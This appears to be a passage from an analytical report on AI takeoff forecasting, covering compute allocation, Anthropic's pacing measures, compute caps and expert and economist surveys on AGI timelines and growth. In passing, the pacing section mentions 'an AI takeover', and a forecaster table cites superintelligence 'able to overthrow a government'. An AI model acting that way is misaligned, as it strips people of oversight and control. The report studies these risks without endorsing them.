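Revenue from wide use of AI pays for the chips that later research needs. Anthropic expects to incur computing commitments of more than $100 billion a year by the end of 2030, which is above its current annualised revenue. It therefore needs much higher sales or more money from investors to keep its computing power growing as planned. If customers adopt AI slowly, a takeoff that needs more chips would start later and be less steep.

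In the short run, however, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of an AI company that uses 64% of its computing power to make its AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. If the company expects its research to speed up sharply, it might keep chips for research and sell less. AI's share of the economy would then stay small because takeoff was steep, whereas the usual argument is that a small share shows takeoff is far away.

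A takeoff that starts in a small part of the economy can still end up involving nearly all of it, as in the fast view Cotra describes. The initial share is a better guide to when takeoff starts than to how far it spreads, because a takeoff that can begin inside a few companies doesn't have to wait for robots, mines and power stations. If AI needs the whole industrial base to keep improving, takeoff must start later or go more slowly.

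### What slowing AI down would change

Companies and governments can also try to change the outcomes being forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says that Anthropic wanted to secure the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

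The effect on dangerous AI may be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay affects only one training run, so Anthropic can keep finding better algorithms in the meantime. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

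Anthropic is adopting a second measure from Amodei's essay as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The table compares these measures with Larsen and Dean's proposal to limit research on capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) are the milestones from the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown.

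| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks to the SAR, about 4 weeks to TED-AI |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months to the SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | about a year to the intelligence explosion |

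All four estimates are rough, and all come from people at the AI Futures Project. Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

The six-week delay mainly postpones takeoff, because it happens once and leaves later research cycles as short as before. A waiting period also makes takeoff less steep, because the company has to wait again for each new model, which delays TED-AI by more than the SAR. The 14-day version seems to add about two weeks between the two milestones, and the longer version one and a half to three months. These figures are differences between medians, though, so the median gap could change by a different amount. The wait also sets a minimum length for any research cycle that relies on the newest model,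 and by Ord's theorem, progress can't reach infinity in a finite time if every cycle has such a minimum.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI needs six more generations once it is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, but the real delay would probably be shorter because the company can keep doing research with its previous model. Lifland's estimate of four weeks is consistent with this. If Ruth is right that only six months separate AGI from superintelligence, four more weeks would be noticeable, but her takeoff would still be very different from Colin's.

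The cap on computing power would affect all three forecasts. Larsen and Dean give an example with a slightly looser cap, in which the company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumed, research would slow to a little over half its former pace, or to about 30% of it if AI did all the research labour and ran on the same chips. Customers would get 2.7 times as much computing power, so AI could spread further through the economy before it became much more capable.

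elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer caps to waiting periods but would ideally combine them, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long term. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, contrasts this kind of "pacing", which sets how fast AI develops, with a pause that stops progress and then lets it resume, perhaps in a worse position.

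A cap can have the same problem as a pause if it ends suddenly. The company could move the chips that served customers back to research, along with those it had bought with the extra revenue. This would be another hardware overhang, so a cap that made takeoff less steep in 2027 could make it steeper in 2028. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on more durable limits.

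## What forecasters say about each question

Most surveys about the future of AI ask mainly for dates. A few also ask how quickly progress will speed up after a milestone or how fast the economy will grow, and the answers often differ from what you would expect from the dates.

### Surveys of AI researchers up to 2024

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and, separately, how long superintelligence would take to follow. The experts expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years, which fits both Ruth's six months and Colin's fifteen years.

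AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. All four surveys came before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so they mostly record what researchers used to expect.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers to two questions about steepness from the 2016 survey. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years. AI Impacts also described an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. 29% of respondents thought this argument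 was likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely.

These answers are consistent, because a dramatic increase could take decades and fall well short of tenfold. But someone could quote the 80% to show that researchers expected a fast takeoff, or the 50% to show that they didn't.

### How wording changes the answers

The median dates in the 2023 survey were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attributed the gap to full automation also requiring deployment.

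The wording of the question doesn't support that explanation. AI Impacts counted an occupation as automatable if machines "could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the two dates should be about the same. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and didn't know what caused the gap. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of everything a surgeon or teacher is responsible for, while "task" makes them think of something like a test question. Whatever the cause, the 69 years are poor evidence about how long companies will take to adopt AI.

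The gap between the two milestones was much smaller for the earliest plausible dates. Researchers gave the first milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and the second a 10% chance by 2037.

AI Impacts also asked for dates in two ways. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the milestone was within a given number of years. The second version tends to produce later dates, so AI Impacts combines the answers to both.

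A subtler problem affected the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute tracks the views of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. Its report originally gave a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but panellists had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

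The two numbers can differ widely. A panellist who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another might think there is a 60% chance that progress will be rapid enough for nearly everyone to call it rapid.

### The 2026 panel on dates and impact

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results. The institute asked for the chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in what year. It defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

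- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree this century. Assuming it would, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have some of the best records in forecasting tournaments, also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

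It would be easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But that leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Including it cuts the chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40%, and the chance reaches 50% only around 2057. (This is approximate, because the medians of two separate answers needn't come from the same person.)

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts went out of date almost immediately. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Panellists who underestimated progress over the next few months might still be right about 2050,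 but that error is a reason to trust their dates less.

The panel also forecast AI's impact in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance.

Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may arise because the first figure is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, and the second is a median. Some experts may also expect AI to transform the world without meeting the panel's demanding definition of AGI.

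Among people who answered both times, experts' average forecast on this scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

### Growth if AI progress is rapid

The best survey evidence on economic effects comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which specified how capable AI would be and by when, then asked about growth. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

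In the "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms all software engineers and runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. In the "moderate" scenario, AI completes five-day coding tasks and runs partly autonomous laboratories. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. The growth figures in the table are medians for the United States and come partly from Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

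| | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% |
| Yearly growth, whatever happens with AI | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth in 2030 if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Yearly growth in 2050 if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |

Economists and AI experts therefore agree closely about how soon AI will improve but disagree about how much that will affect the economy. Output doubles in 20 years at the economists' growth rate of 3.5%, and in about 13 years at the AI experts' rate of 5.3%. After 20 years, the economy would be about 40% larger at the AI experts' rate than at the economists'.

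Both forecasts fall far short of a takeoff by Christiano's test, which requires growth of 19% a year for the first four-year doubling. The economists' 80% range for 2050 is 1% to 7% growth, and output growing at 7% a year takes ten years to double. The test uses world output and the survey used American output, but that can't explain such a large gap.

Economists also expected people to keep doing much of the work. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and economists attributed only about half of the decline to AI. They explained their growth forecasts by citing bottlenecks, slow adoption, ageing populations and trade wars. Some thought a mass departure from work in the rapid scenario could itself reduce output.

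Slow growth is a strange forecast if one takes the scenario literally. Robots that outperform people in nearly every factory task could build more robots, as in Binder's industrial explosion, and the scenario gives them twenty years to do it. The medians don't show whether respondents had good reasons to expect slow growth anyway or pictured something much weaker than the scenario described.

### Named forecasters in late 2026

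Some forecasters moved their dates sharply after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The forecasting group Sentinel, for example, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the updates went in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He also listed six things a "timeline" can measure, including the time until AI takes over AI research, until it affects the physical world, and until people can no longer change the outcome.

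*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) has the fullest recent exchange on when takeoff starts and how steep it is, between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gave his estimates in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to a Digg report from November. He means AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a weaker milestone than AI that beats the best experts.

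A blank cell means the forecaster gave no estimate in the statements that row is based on. Cowen's estimate, from 2025, and the two entries marked "earlier" are older than the rest.

| Forecaster | Date | Steepness | Economic share or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Over 50% for a software explosion within three years | World output doubles in a year or less once superintelligence exists (earlier) |
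| Ege Erdil | About 20% for AI beyond any human expert before 2029 | 10–20% for a software explosion within three years | Full automation by 2040 (median) |
| Paul Christiano | One in three for superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, without a slowdown | 40–50% for a fast takeoff in world output (earlier) | |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Much stronger AI follows quickly | |
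| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | | |
| Shane Legg | 65% for "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | | |
| Tyler Cowen | | | AI adds about half a percentage point a year to growth |

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest. Both thought the difference between about 20% and over 50% wasn't huge, and that either probability was high enough to need a serious plan. They agree that a software explosion might produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to be confident that the feedback loop would continue for many factors of ten. Kokotajlo thinks it probably would, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would then disappear quickly.

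This disagreement about steepness explains most of the gap between their dates. Suppose an explosion would quickly lead to full automation. Erdil's 20% is then his probability of full automation before 2029, and his median of 2040 implies another 30 percentage points between 2029 and 2040. If new evidence raised the 20% to just over 50%, his median would move more than a decade earlier, from 2040 to before 2029, even if he changed his mind about nothing else.

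Legg and Erdil may disagree less about dates than they appear to. If Minimal AGI arrived in 2027 and took several more years to surpass every expert, both their favoured outcomes would happen. Finding out whether they disagree would require asking both about the same milestone, or asking Legg how long the step between the two milestones would take.

Christiano and Kokotajlo both take seriously the possibility of superintelligence in 2027, and they expect automated research to cause it. Christiano was once the leading advocate of "slow" takeoff, but if the scenario he gives a one-in-three chance comes true and superintelligence transforms the economy promptly, takeoff will be fast by his own test. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, except for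 the timing.

For steepness, Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away if a software-only takeoff is possible. Erdil doubts that such a takeoff is possible.

The economic column has the fewest entries. The economists' survey suggests this gap matters because an economist could accept Kokotajlo's date for AI that outperforms people and still give a growth forecast close to Cowen's. Many of the 69 economists would agree with Mina.

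### How recent forecasts have turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

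Todd also scored his own forecasts, some of which he made as a member of LEAP. The table's last column gives the question each result bears on.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Date, and partly steepness |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Date |
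| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 | Date |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 | Date |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Economic share |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Economic share |
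| Effect on output and employment | Small (most forecasters) | Small so far | Economic effect |

Forecasters were most wrong about what AI could do by a certain date. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey predicted a mathematical result about 28 years too late, and Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Forecasts of AI's use and revenue were also too low, but by much less. Forecasters correctly expected the wider economy to change little.

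Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a constant amount, when they rose by something closer to a constant factor. With a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

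None of these results directly tests the steepness of a takeoff, because nobody has yet seen both AGI and superintelligence. The closest thing to a test is Todd's forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark. He expected the score to reach 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a climb of three to four years, but it went from 40% to 94% in about nine months. He was wrong about how steep the climb would be as well as when it would start. However, one benchmark with answers that a computer can check is weak evidence about the step from AGI to superintelligence, and a score that can't exceed 100% has to flatten eventually.

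Todd's only probable overestimate is his forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together had reached only about $131 billion by late November, even though AI had beaten his mathematics forecast by more than three years.
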